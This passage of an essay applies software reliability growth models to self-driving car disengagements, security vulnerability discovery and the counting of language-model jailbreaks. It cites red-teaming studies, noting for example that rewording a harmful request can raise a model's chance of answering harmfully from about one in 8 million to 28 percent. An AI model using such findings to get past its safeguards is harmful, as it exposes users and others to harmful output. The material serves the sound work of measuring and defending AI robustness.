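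Littlewood's model leads to the same conclusion, although it assumes a finite number of faults. With N = 10,000, α = 0.00046 and β = 14 hours, it reproduces the fitted Musa–Okumoto curve almost exactly, both over the first 65 hours and over the next 1,000. Nearly all of the 10,000 faults are so small that no attacker would ever meet them. Raising N to a million and dividing α by 100 barely changes the curve. If N grows without limit while Nα stays fixed, the two models become identical.

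Miller showed that all these models belong to one family, in which the number of faults at rate φ is proportional to φ^(α−1)e^(−βφ). When α is positive, the total number of faults is finite and the family gives Littlewood's model, or something close to it. When α reaches zero, the total becomes infinite and the family gives Musa and Okumoto's model. Values of α between −1 and 0, with β = 0, give Duane's curve, and very large values of α and β give faults of equal size. Since α can pass through zero without any visible change in the data, Miller concluded that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models for a test of limited length.

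An infinite expected number of failures therefore need not be alarming. No program contains infinitely many faults, and Miller treats the infinite models as possible approximations to programs with a large finite number. The failure rate also keeps falling under both the Musa–Okumoto and Duane curves, so a system with no limit on future failures can still become very reliable. Under the infinite models, however, the supply of new faults will not run out within any period that the developer cares about.

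More failures do not necessarily settle the choice. Miller used a hand calculator to simulate a process with no improvement and a constant rate of one failure every two time units, or about 50 failures in 100 units. He compared the true line, t/2, with a Musa–Okumoto curve that reaches 47 failures at 100 units. The random noise in the record was at least as large as the difference between the two, and both would probably have passed a statistical test. Over the next 100 units, however, the line predicts 50 more failures and the curve predicts 27.

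Littlewood and Strigini say that no single model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can identify the best one for a program in advance. They recommend fitting several models and judging which to trust by how well each has forecast later failures. This helps only when enough later failures have occurred to test the forecasts. A bound calculated for the worst possible set of fault sizes removes the need to choose a model, but gives a more pessimistic answer.

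## Checking the forecasts, and the record with self-driving cars

Littlewood and Strigini advised judging growth models by their past forecasts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the realism of a model's assumptions has not proved a good guide to choosing one. For instance, faults of unequal size are more realistic than equal ones, yet van Pul found that Littlewood's model, which assumes unequal faults, often did no better than Jelinski and Moranda's, which assumes equal ones. A model combines assumptions about faults, repairs and test inputs, and correcting one of them can make forecasts worse if its error had been offsetting another. Realistic models also tend to have more parameters, which cannot be estimated precisely from a short failure record.

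A close fit to past failures is not enough either. Three curves fitted the eight invented jailbreaks about equally well, but their forecasts for the next 1,000 hours differed by a factor of 22. Shape of Code notes that a good fit to a few data points was the usual test in the 1970s, when every paper introduced its own model. That test uses only data that the model's parameters have already been adjusted to match.

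Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, offered ways to choose a model for a particular program rather than looking for the best model in general. After each failure, the user fits every candidate model to the record so far and writes down its forecast of the time until the next failure. When that failure occurs, the user scores the forecasts, adds the new time to the record and repeats the process. A record of 100 failures provides nearly 100 such tests, each on a time not yet used to fit the model.

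### The u-plot

Each forecast is a probability distribution for the next gap, but only one gap occurs, so it is hard to judge a single forecast right or wrong. The u-plot therefore pools many forecasts. For each forecast, the user calculates u, the probability the model assigned to a gap no longer than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, the u values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, for example. The plot shows, for each x, the share of u values no greater than x, and for a well-calibrated model it stays close to the diagonal. A model that is too optimistic predicts longer gaps than those that occur, so its u values are low and its plot lies above the diagonal, while the plot of a model that is too pessimistic lies below it.

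The eight invented jailbreaks, the first of which took 2 hours to find, can serve as an example, with two simple rules in place of growth models. Both rules treat the next gap as exponentially distributed. The constant-rate rule assumes no improvement, so its mean forecast is the average of the gaps so far. The slowing rule uses Duane's curve with b = ½, which makes the current failure rate half the average rate so far, so its mean forecast is twice that of the constant-rate rule. Before the fifth jailbreak, the average gap was 3.5 hours. The fifth gap was 9 hours, so u = 1 − e^(−9/3.5) = 0.92 under the constant-rate rule.

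| Jailbreak | Actual gap (hours) | Constant-rate mean (hours) | Constant-rate u | Slowing-rule mean (hours) | Slowing-rule u | Running likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 3rd | 5 | 2.5 | 0.86 | 5.0 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| 4th | 4 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 6.7 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 5th | 9 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 7.0 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| 6th | 8 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 9.2 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
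| 7th | 14 | 5.2 | 0.93 | 10.3 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| 8th | 20 | 6.4 | 0.96 | 12.9 | 0.79 | 13.0 |

The constant-rate rule is clearly too pessimistic. The lowest of its seven u values is 0.70, and correct forecasts would produce seven values that high only about once in 4,400 records. The slowing rule also leans towards pessimism, with six of its seven values above 0.5, but correct forecasts would put at least six values above 0.5 about one time in sixteen.

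An inaccurate model can still have a u-plot close to the diagonal. If its forecasts are too optimistic early in the record and too pessimistic later, the two errors can cancel out in the plot.

### The prequential likelihood ratio

To compare two models, the user looks at the probability density each gave to the gap that occurred. For the fifth jailbreak, the slowing rule gave a 9-hour gap a density of (1/7)e^(−9/7) = 0.039, and the constant-rate rule gave it (1/3.5)e^(−9/3.5) = 0.022. The ratio is 1.8 in favour of the slowing rule. The running product of these ratios is the prequential likelihood ratio ("prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential"), shown in the last column of the table. Only the fourth jailbreak, which came sooner than the slowing rule predicted, moved the ratio towards the constant-rate rule. By the eighth, the ratio was 13 in favour of the slowing rule.

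This comparison heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something that then happens. After the third jailbreak, the best Jelinski–Moranda estimate was that none remained, which gave the fourth a density of zero. The model's likelihood ratio against either simple rule therefore drops to zero, and no later accurate forecast can raise it.

A post in the mailing-list thread *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* describes the u-plot as an "absolute" check on one model and the likelihood comparison as a way to choose among competing models. Both are necessary because the model that does best in the comparison may still be badly biased.

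### Recalibration

If a model's errors are consistent, the user can correct for them. *Recalibrating software reliability models* (Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues, 1990) uses the u-plot as the correction. The user replaces each probability p from the model with the height of the u-plot at p, which is the share of past u values no greater than p. If gaps to which the model gave a probability of 80 percent have occurred only half the time, the corrected probability is 50 percent.

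After the eighth jailbreak, the average gap is 8.1 hours. The constant-rate rule gives a median of 5.6 hours for the next gap, and the slowing rule gives 11.3. But the middle value of u for the constant-rate rule was 0.86, so half of the past gaps lasted beyond the time by which the next jailbreak had an 86 percent chance of happening under that rule. For the next gap, that time is 16.3 hours, which becomes the recalibrated median. The middle value for the slowing rule was 0.63, which also gives a recalibrated median of 16.3 hours.

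The two medians match exactly only because one rule's mean forecast is always twice the other's. With real models, recalibration should narrow the disagreement without removing it. Seven past forecasts are also too few for a reliable correction. Brocklehurst and colleagues report that the technique improved predictions in simulations, but it relies on the model erring in the same way as before. Each correction uses only earlier forecasts, so the user can score the recalibrated model one step at a time, like any other.

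### 528 handovers to a human driver

Self-driving cars provide some of the best data for trying these methods on a system that learns. California requires companies that test such cars on its public roads to report every disengagement, in which a human driver takes over because the car's system calls for it or because the driver judges that the car is not proceeding safely. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and companies also report how many miles their cars drove each month, so the data include both a long list of failures and a measure of exposure, which is rare for AI systems.

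Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of road tests by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, which recorded 528 disengagements while the company kept updating its software. They argued that checking forecasts matters even more for such cars than for conventional software, because outsiders know too little about how the cars learn and so can't choose a growth model in advance. They used a toolset with eight growth models and published curves for five: Goel–Okumoto, Duane, Musa–Okumoto, Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall. After each disengagement, every model gave a median forecast of the miles to the next one.

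Waymo had reported only monthly totals, but the models require the number of miles between one disengagement and the next. The researchers scattered each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, as a Poisson process would, and repeated this to see how much the results depended on it. Since there were about ten disengagements a month on average, the trend from month to month is real but the individual gaps are largely simulated. The growth models also assume something close to Poisson behaviour within a short period, so they may look better calibrated on the simulated gaps than they would on the true ones.

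The models disagreed, as they usually do. Goel and Okumoto's forecasts were the most optimistic, while the two models by Littlewood and his colleagues were more pessimistic. The u-plots showed that most of the models were biased in one direction or the other. Musa and Okumoto's model was the best calibrated.

Recalibration brought the forecasts closer together and greatly reduced the bias of most models, although it made Musa and Okumoto's slightly more pessimistic. The likelihood ratios then showed that, after about the 400th disengagement, the other four models were consistently more accurate than Goel and Okumoto's, all by the same margin. Those four predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the distances between disengagements are exponentially distributed, the average is roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

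Zhao and colleagues caution that a leading model can fall behind as more failures come in. The checks therefore have to continue as long as anyone uses the forecasts.

### Other companies and other curves

Musa and Okumoto's curve had already done well in a simpler study. *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) fitted it to monthly disengagement totals from Waymo, which had driven over 1.4 million miles in California, and from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. Merkel compared it with the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve in which failures come slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The monthly totals didn't give the exact gaps between disengagements, so Merkel could not use the standard likelihood formula and instead minimised the squared distance between each curve and the cumulative totals.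 The typical error was about 2.5 disengagements for Musa and Okumoto's curve at both companies, compared with 5.7 at Waymo and 7.6 at Cruise for the Gompertz curve.

Merkel then tested a longer forecast by fitting the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and comparing their predictions with the data from the remaining months. The fitting program found no plausible Gompertz curve for either company. Musa and Okumoto's curve predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, though Merkel judged both forecasts broadly consistent with the data. The confidence intervals were fairly wide, especially for Cruise.

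This is encouraging but limited evidence. There was only one long forecast for each company, whereas the Waymo study by Zhao and colleagues included more than 500 successive forecasts. Cumulative totals make any smooth curve look good, because each total includes all the earlier ones. Miles driven in California were also an incomplete measure of Waymo's debugging. Merkel points out that the company also tested in simulation and on a private track, and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, where it did not have to disclose disengagements. The cars in California presumably benefited from faults found in all this other testing.

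The Gompertz curve did better in later data. Since December 2017, companies have reported the date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, by Min, Hong and colleagues, uses these dates to fit models by maximum likelihood to two years of tests by four companies. In the models, the number of disengagements on a given day is proportional to the miles driven, but the rate per mile changes over calendar time, so improvements made away from California's roads can also lower it.

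| Company | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Disengagements per thousand miles | Best standard curve | Estimated rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | Gompertz | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | Gompertz | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | Weibull | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | Musa–Okumoto | 0.6 throughout |

At the start of this period, Waymo had about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles, or one every 10,000 miles, which agrees well with the estimate by Zhao and colleagues. Pony AI's apparent improvement is harder to interpret. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so its very high starting rate is based on few miles. Zoox's rate did not improve, and Musa and Okumoto's curve ranked best there only because it can describe a constant rate with fewer parameters than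 the other curves.

The choice of "best" curve also deserves little weight. Min and colleagues ranked the curves by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. For Waymo, the Gompertz curve scored 2,769.70 and Musa and Okumoto's scored 2,769.78, which is effectively a tie. A spline, a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces, scored 2,756.21. It could follow rises and falls in the disengagement rate that all the standard curves smoothed over.

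More data would not necessarily make a curve of the wrong shape accurate. In simulations for a 2021 preprint of the same study, Hong, Min and colleagues generated failures from a process whose rate changed direction several times, then fitted a Gompertz curve to them. The error stayed large even as the number of simulated cars grew from 50 to 1,000. They did not test forecasts in either version of the study, so the spline, which fitted the data best for three of the four companies, might predict the next month worse than a simpler curve.

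A more recent attempt failed at the fitting stage. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) applied a power law, the type of curve Duane used, to disengagements of Waymo cars in San Francisco. For cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, disengagements caused by software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then less frequent, with a marked drop after about six months. Under a power law, the failure rate can only keep falling, keep rising or stay constant, so the curve fitted poorly and the researchers concluded that they could not forecast from it. They suggested other curves that allow a rise and fall, but did not fit them. They also had no information on software versions, so they had to assume that all the cars received the same updates together.

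Jäger and colleagues found no such improvement in disengagements caused by perception, where a sensor system fails to detect objects accurately. After about 100 days of service, the rate per day was nearly constant. The rate per mile increased, especially in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. A single curve for all of Waymo's disengagements would have combined a problem that was improving with one that was not.

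### Fewer disengagements and safer cars

A car's safety depends on how often it gets into danger and nobody intervenes in time. Even a perfect forecast of disengagements would not measure this. Some disengagements prevent an accident and others are only precautions, and Merkel found too little information in the companies' reports to tell them apart.

Zhao and colleagues argue that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. As the driving software improves, the human driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, and may therefore become worse at taking over. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, and its driver catches 99 of them and crashes in the other one. After an update, the car gets into only 50, but the driver is less alert and catches 48. Disengagements fall from 99 to 48 per million miles, while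 crashes rise from one to two.

Companies can also lower the disengagement rate without improving the car. Merkel warns that if regulators based approval on disengagements, manufacturers might change their software and tell drivers not to take over in marginal cases. A developer could similarly reduce its count of jailbreaks by narrowing its definition of a harmful answer.

Crash records did not show the same progress. Merkel cites an earlier analysis of Waymo's accidents through 2017, which found that accidents rose in proportion to distance driven. Merkel suggests that other drivers caused many of the accidents and that safety drivers prevented others, so the cars may still have improved. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that nobody could infer the trend in accidents from the trend in disengagements.

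Jäger and colleagues assessed safety by assuming a constant crash rate instead of using a growth model. They counted crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over 1.24 million miles in San Francisco, judged the cars to be at fault in five, and compared this with human ride-hail drivers in the same city. They classed two of the five crashes as carrying a meaningful risk of injury, and on that basis had 97.6 percent confidence that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers. The result is based on actual crashes, though it depends on their own reading of crash reports that were sometimes vague.

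### The latest change

Growth models have another limitation that better data would not remove. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to use needs to know about the latest version, but the failure record comes entirely from earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that after years of accurate forecasts, the newest update could still depart from the trend and even raise the failure rate sharply. The model's forecast would not change until the next failure.

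One failure may not reveal the problem either. If a model predicts a median of 7,500 miles to the next disengagement and an update triples the disengagement rate, the true median drops to 2,500 miles. But a disengagement after 2,500 miles would not look unusual, because the model gives a 21 percent chance of a gap that short or shorter. With more than 500 earlier gaps in the record, adding this one would barely change the fitted curve. Several short gaps in a row would stand out, but by then the faulty version would have driven thousands of miles.

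The u-plot and the likelihood ratio also use only past forecasts. They can show that the reliability model has forecast well through the kinds of updates made so far, but not whether it will do so after the latest change. For a language model, that change is the newest patch or release, which is the version that attackers and ordinary users are using.

Zhao and colleagues therefore rule out growth models for deciding whether a safety-critical system meets its requirements. For deaths and crashes, they use conservative Bayesian inference, a separate method that combines test results with limited prior beliefs. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that for software in general, only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

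Zhao and colleagues still recommend growth models for planning tests, provided there is plenty of data and someone keeps checking and recalibrating the forecasts. At the rate estimated for Waymo, another 100,000 miles should produce about nine or ten disengagements. This forecast helps a manager decide how many cars to send out and how many engineers to assign. Merkel adds that manufacturers could use such forecasts to judge whether further investment is worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a growth model could supply the starting beliefs for a separate assessment of the current version.

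A planner can tolerate occasional surprises. If an update is harmful, the next few weeks of testing produce more disengagements than expected, and the company revises its schedule while safety drivers are still in the cars to take over.

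## Security flaws found by attackers

Vulnerabilities are software faults that attackers can use to break into or damage a system. People find most of them by deliberately searching, whereas Waymo's cars dealt with whatever traffic they happened to meet. In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment (2005) examined whether growth models still work when people search for faults deliberately, as they also do to find jailbreaks.

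Attackers looking for flaws give a program different inputs from those it receives in ordinary use. A clerk at the courier's office enters real parcels, while an attacker might enter a weight of minus one kilogram or a postcode a million characters long. A fault that almost never causes trouble in ordinary use can therefore cause frequent failures under attack. Ozment defends the models by arguing that, over a long period and across many users, a program will receive every possible kind of input. That is not enough, because the mix of inputs also has to stay stable, and attackers change it whenever they learn a new technique.

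Deliberate search also makes the calendar a bad clock. Ozment notes that growth models can use calendar time only after a correction for the number of testers and the days they work. Public vulnerability reports don't include the number of people searching, let alone their skill. The monthly count is a product of two things:

discoveries per month = hours of search per month × discoveries per hour of search

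If the searchers' skill stays the same, only the number of discoveries per hour of searching reflects the state of the software. If that rate halves over a year while the number of searchers doubles, the monthly count stays flat and the software appears not to have improved.

### Fifty-four months of OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers emphasise security and keep a public record of every change to the code. Ozment collected the vulnerabilities found in version 2.2 between December 1997 and May 2002, then searched the old source code to find when each one was introduced and fixed. Excluding those introduced in later versions gave the fixed starting population that growth models require.

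Discoveries of security flaws are hard to count because people often find several related flaws at once, and outside suppliers sometimes release one update that repairs several flaws they had kept secret. Jailbreaks raise the same problem. Ozment counted 79 flaws individually, but only 68 discoveries after grouping the related and bundled ones. None of the seven growth models passed all the checks on the list of 79. This was expected, since the models assume that discoveries are independent, and on that list one find often led straight to the next. Three models passed on the list of 68, though Ozment acknowledged that filtering data is always suspect, even when theory justifies it.

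Musa's logarithmic model, also known as the Musa–Okumoto curve, was the most accurate of the three. It estimated that the discovery rate had fallen from 0.059 to 0.031 per day, that the next discovery would take 42.5 days on average, and that people had found 58.4 percent of the vulnerabilities.

The last two figures are less reliable than they appear. A rate of 0.031 per day implies a wait of about 32 days, close to the 33.1 and 33.8 days from the other two models. The percentage is odder still, because the Musa–Okumoto curve has no upper limit and so gives no total against which to measure the 68 discoveries. Ozment took the percentage from the "purification level", a normalised score that reaches one when a program has no vulnerabilities left. The second-best model gave 50.5 percent.

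### The Laplace test

Ozment also checked whether the discovery rate had fallen at all. The Laplace test, a standard way to do this, starts from the assumption of a constant average rate. In that case the discovery times scatter evenly over the observation period T, and their average should be close to T/2. If the rate is falling, the discoveries bunch towards the start and the average comes earlier. The Laplace factor measures how much earlier:

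U = (average discovery time − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the average of n evenly scattered times. If the rate is constant, the factor falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 percent of the time, so analysts usually treat a factor below −1.96 as evidence of a falling rate.

The eight invented jailbreaks took 65 hours to find. Since the eighth discovery ended the record, only the first seven times count. They average 18.6 hours, against a midpoint of 32.5, and the standard deviation of that average is 7.1 hours. This gives a Laplace factor of −1.96, which is right on the threshold. The earlier result for these data was also borderline, because Spreij's w and the Laplace factor both depend on the same sum of discovery times.

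The 68 discoveries in Ozment's data did not reach the threshold. There were 19 in 1998, 17 in each of the next two years, 13 in 2001 and 2 in the first five months of 2002. Spreading each year's discoveries evenly over its months gives a factor of roughly −1.5. So three growth models had passed their accuracy checks on data that might show no reliability growth. Ozment called the results inconclusive and began gathering three more years of data.

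### Whether the supply runs down

The argument had started a year earlier, when Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned the value of finding and publishing vulnerabilities. Publication leads to a repair, but it also informs attackers who had not known about the flaw, and many users install repairs late. By Rescorla's reckoning, publishing reduces the harm only if

p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

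where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw, C₁ is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about it, and C₂ is the cost of attacks after everyone does. If a program has so many flaws that years of searching barely reduce their number, two people will rarely find the same one. In that case p is close to zero and publication does more harm than good.

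Rescorla tested whether security flaws were being depleted in four programs listed in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities: Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. Rescorla fitted straight lines and Goel–Okumoto curves to the data and found no significant decline in the rate of discovery for any program, though the Windows data were too irregular for the curve-fitting to work. The Laplace factor crossed the threshold for a significant decline only at the very end of each record, where Rescorla considered the data too incomplete to trust. When flaws from many programs were grouped by the year in which they entered the code, the rate of discovery clearly declined for flaws from 1999 but not for those from 1997, 1998 or 2000.

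Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws produced a declining rate of discovery, with half found within about 34 months. But recent programs cannot contain old flaws, so pooling exaggerates the decline. Rescorla treated the pooled result as the most favourable case for depletion, and thought the data could not rule out a constant rate.

Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*. They followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from version 2.3 and collected 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the code when that version came out. People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. If the rate were constant, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than one in 500 studies. The Laplace factor became significant by the end of the sixth year. Only one of seven models, Musa's logarithmic model, passed the checks this time. By its estimate,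 the rate had dropped from 0.051 to 0.024 per day and people had found 67.6 percent of the older flaws.

Ozment and Schechter criticised Rescorla for using an index that often fails to list the old versions affected by a flaw, and for testing only two models without checking the models' forecasts. But the missing versions can't easily explain why Rescorla found no depletion. As Rescorla had pointed out, they make flaws look younger than they are, and so make depletion look faster.

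The length of the records probably explains more. OpenBSD's decline took six years to become significant, while Rescorla's records for FreeBSD and Red Hat covered only about three. Windows NT and Solaris are harder to explain this way, since each had more than 100 flaws over about seven years. Some programs may run low on findable flaws while others don't. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers paid attention to security, so a decline there doesn't imply one in Windows.

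Their data also allow a rough check on Ozment's earlier fit, which used discoveries up to May 2002. A constant rate would have led to about 53 more discoveries by November 2005, and Musa's logarithmic curve, extended from Ozment's fitted rates, to about 34. Ozment and Schechter list 29. Their list starts from version 2.3 and Ozment's from 2.2, so the two differ slightly, but the curve clearly did better than the constant rate. Measuring by calendar time evidently worked well enough for that program in those years.

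The decline seems to have lasted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from nine years of the Firefox browser. They conclude that both programs became more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. The improvement came from old code in which people had already found many of the flaws. At least 61 percent of the lines in OpenBSD 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3, so fixing flaws in the old code still reduced the number left. Retraining a language model may not leave a comparable part of it unchanged.

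Neither side of the dispute could measure how much effort people put into finding vulnerabilities. Ozment believed that many more people were looking in 2002 than in 1997. If so, flaws were becoming scarce faster than the counts indicate. Rescorla worried that people may lose interest in an ageing program, which would make its flaws appear to become scarce faster than they really do. This matters less for OpenBSD, because anyone who examined the latest version was still reading mostly old code.

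Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, came closer to measuring effort by counting the people who submitted repairs. For Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and for the web server Tomcat, this number rose and fell in proportion to the number of vulnerabilities repaired. This fits the idea that vulnerability counts follow effort, but a rush of newly reported flaws would also bring in more people to repair them.

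### An S-shaped curve

In 2005 Alhazmi and Malaiya built changing attention into the curve itself. Their model makes the discovery rate proportional both to the number of vulnerabilities already found, Ω, and to the number still hidden:

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

B is the total number of vulnerabilities and A sets the speed. The first factor, Ω, stands in for growing attention, as a new program gains users and attackers learn how it works. The second, B − Ω, represents depletion. Solving the equation gives

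Ω(t) = B / (1 + BCe^(−ABt))

where C depends on the starting point. The curve climbs slowly at first, then almost in a straight line, and finally levels off at B.

With B = 100 and A = 0.01 per year, the model predicts 9 discoveries a year when 10 vulnerabilities are known, 25 when 50 are known, and 9 again when 90 are known. A low discovery rate can therefore mean that hardly anyone has started looking or that hardly any vulnerabilities are left. Until the curve begins to flatten, the data also contain little information about B, the same problem Jelinski and Moranda had with N.

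Ozment found an initial rise in OpenBSD's discovery rate, probably because the number of users jumped after the release, and suggested that an S-shaped model might suit such data best, but none of the models that passed the accuracy checks was S-shaped. In 2014, Massacci and Nguyen compared the main vulnerability discovery models on web browsers. A straight line worked best for the first six to twelve months after a release, and S-shaped logistic curves did better after that. A straight line can be useful for short-term forecasts, but it doesn't estimate how many flaws remain.

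Alhazmi and Malaiya also proposed a version that replaces calendar time with a measure of effort based on how many people use the program. This is an improvement in principle, but Ozment doubted that the number of users reliably indicates how many people are searching for vulnerabilities. A few experts with better tools can also change the discovery rate while the number of users stays the same.

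### The surge of 2026

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue is the largest public list of vulnerabilities, and it gives each published flaw its own number. The catalogue grew by 47,801 records in 2025, or just under 4,000 a month, according to the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. In 2026 the monthly figure rose from 5,649 in April to 9,756 in July and 17,223 in November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for the year by 13 November. That was more than twice the total for 2025.

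Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to searches with AI, though this is an expert's judgement rather than a count. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *state of exploitation 1h 2026* lists only 1,061 vulnerabilities directly attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about 3 percent of the records that Epoch AI counts for those months. The true share must be higher, since nobody has to disclose the tools they used, but the public record can't show how much higher.

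Some of the rise came from changes in record-keeping. In May, when the count was 46 percent above one version of the year's forecast, Gamblin (2026) wrote in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* that software had not suddenly become less secure, and attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly expanded their reporting. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* describes GitHub and VulnCheck adding old flaws to the catalogue, and mentions the growing amount of software in the world. However, most of the surge came after May, and in September the count passed Gamblin's revised full-year forecast of 65,632.

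Published vulnerabilities also rose sharply for individual suppliers. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, reports that by mid-May they were up 563 percent for Google's Chrome browser, 170 percent for the Apache software projects and 157 percent for Mozilla. Chrome's code is unlikely to have become more than six times as faulty in a few months.

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had good reason to trust its forecasting methods, which missed the 2025 total by only about 7.5 percent. Its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427 records, with a 90 percent range from 30,012 to 117,673, as SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* reports. By the end of November, Epoch AI's count stood at 106,057, and another month like November would take it to about 123,000, above the top of the range. FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* explains that the association had used time-series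 models, which extend past trends in the counts. These are not reliability growth models, but they also measure time by the calendar, and years of accurate forecasts did not indicate that records would soon accumulate faster.

A growth model would do worse, because it would treat the extra discoveries as evidence about the software. Suppose a program starts with 200 flaws that are equally hard to find, and each hour of search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any particular one. People search for 500 hours a month during the first year. Then AI tools raise the effort to the equivalent of 2,500 hours a month. Developers fix each flaw as soon as it is found and add no new ones.

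| Month | Hours of search | Expected discoveries | Discoveries per 1,000 hours | Flaws left at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 190 |
| 12 | 500 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 110 |
| 13 | 2,500 | 24.3 | 9.7 | 85 |
| 14 | 2,500 | 18.9 | 7.6 | 67 |
| 18 | 2,500 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 24 |

Monthly discoveries more than quadruple between months 12 and 13, about the same increase as between an average month of 2025 and November 2026. A Goel–Okumoto curve that fitted the first year perfectly would predict 5.4 discoveries in month 13, but there are 24. At the old monthly rate per flaw, that many discoveries would require about 500 flaws at the start of the month, and the program has 110. An analyst who measured time in calendar months would conclude that a recent update had added hundreds of flaws. Month 18 still has more discoveries than month 12, although more than three-quarters of the flaws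 present in month 12 are gone. Discoveries per 1,000 hours of search decline throughout.

A developer who counts jailbreaks per month without recording the effort behind them would make the same error. It could also make the model look more reliable than it is. If skilled attackers moved on to a competitor's model, the monthly count would drop and the growth curve would make the latest patches look effective.

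Epoch AI dates the flaws in the real catalogue by publication, not discovery, so the monthly count depends partly on how fast people can check, repair and publish what the tools find. Even a perfect record of search hours would not correct for this. VulnCheck reports that Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives software maintainers access to its models for finding flaws, had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had become published CVE records. Help Net Security points out that a dip in the count may only mean that some of the staff who process reports were away.

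The totals also can't rule out that some of the software got worse. The age of the flaws would be better evidence. If most of the 2026 discoveries were in code that had not changed for years, the increase would have to come from the search for flaws. If they were mostly in new code, careless programming would be a serious possible cause. To find out, researchers would have to trace each flaw to the version that introduced it. Ozment did this by hand for 79 flaws, but the catalogue now gains more than that every few hours.

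## What counts as one fault in a language model

A developer who records the effort behind every jailbreak still has to decide whether two jailbreaks count as the same fault. Ozment had a mild version of this problem with OpenBSD, where grouping related flaws reduced the count from 79 to 68, but programmers could at least identify the lines of code that each repair changed. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and researchers can rarely tell which of them allow a jailbreak. At least four things could therefore count as one fault: a prompt, a technique, a pairing of a technique with a forbidden request, or an underlying weakness in the model.

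### Four candidate units

Prompts are the easiest unit to record, but their number is practically unlimited. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no jailbreak. They estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful answer, and found that rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent under the most effective rewording. If every wording counts as a separate fault, each fault has countless similar wordings that produce harmful answers at very different rates.

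Counting each attack technique as one fault gives a shorter list, but its length depends on how techniques are grouped. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a language model to extract tactics from jailbreak prompts, then merged those with similar definitions, using a clustering threshold of 0.75. A different threshold could have given a different number of tactics from the same prompts. Techniques also overlap. Most of the attack conversations analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) received several technique labels, so someone logging a success could attribute it to either of two techniques or to their combination.

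The same study's results support counting pairings instead. Participants attacked nine tasks, and only one technique, used on its own, succeeded at least once on every task. A count of techniques would treat it the same as one that worked on a single task. But pairings multiply quickly. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) combines every tactic in its collection with each of 28,000 plain requests, so a dozen tactics would give 336,000 pairings. A universal jailbreak that worked on all of those requests would count as one fault by technique and 28,000 by pairing.

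An underlying weakness is the closest equivalent to a software fault and the hardest to observe. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared models' internal activity on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks of the same type formed clusters, and in the Vicuna models some related types clustered together, as they might if they exploited the same weakness. The pattern was less clear in two other models, and the paper warns that similar clusters need not reflect similar processes.

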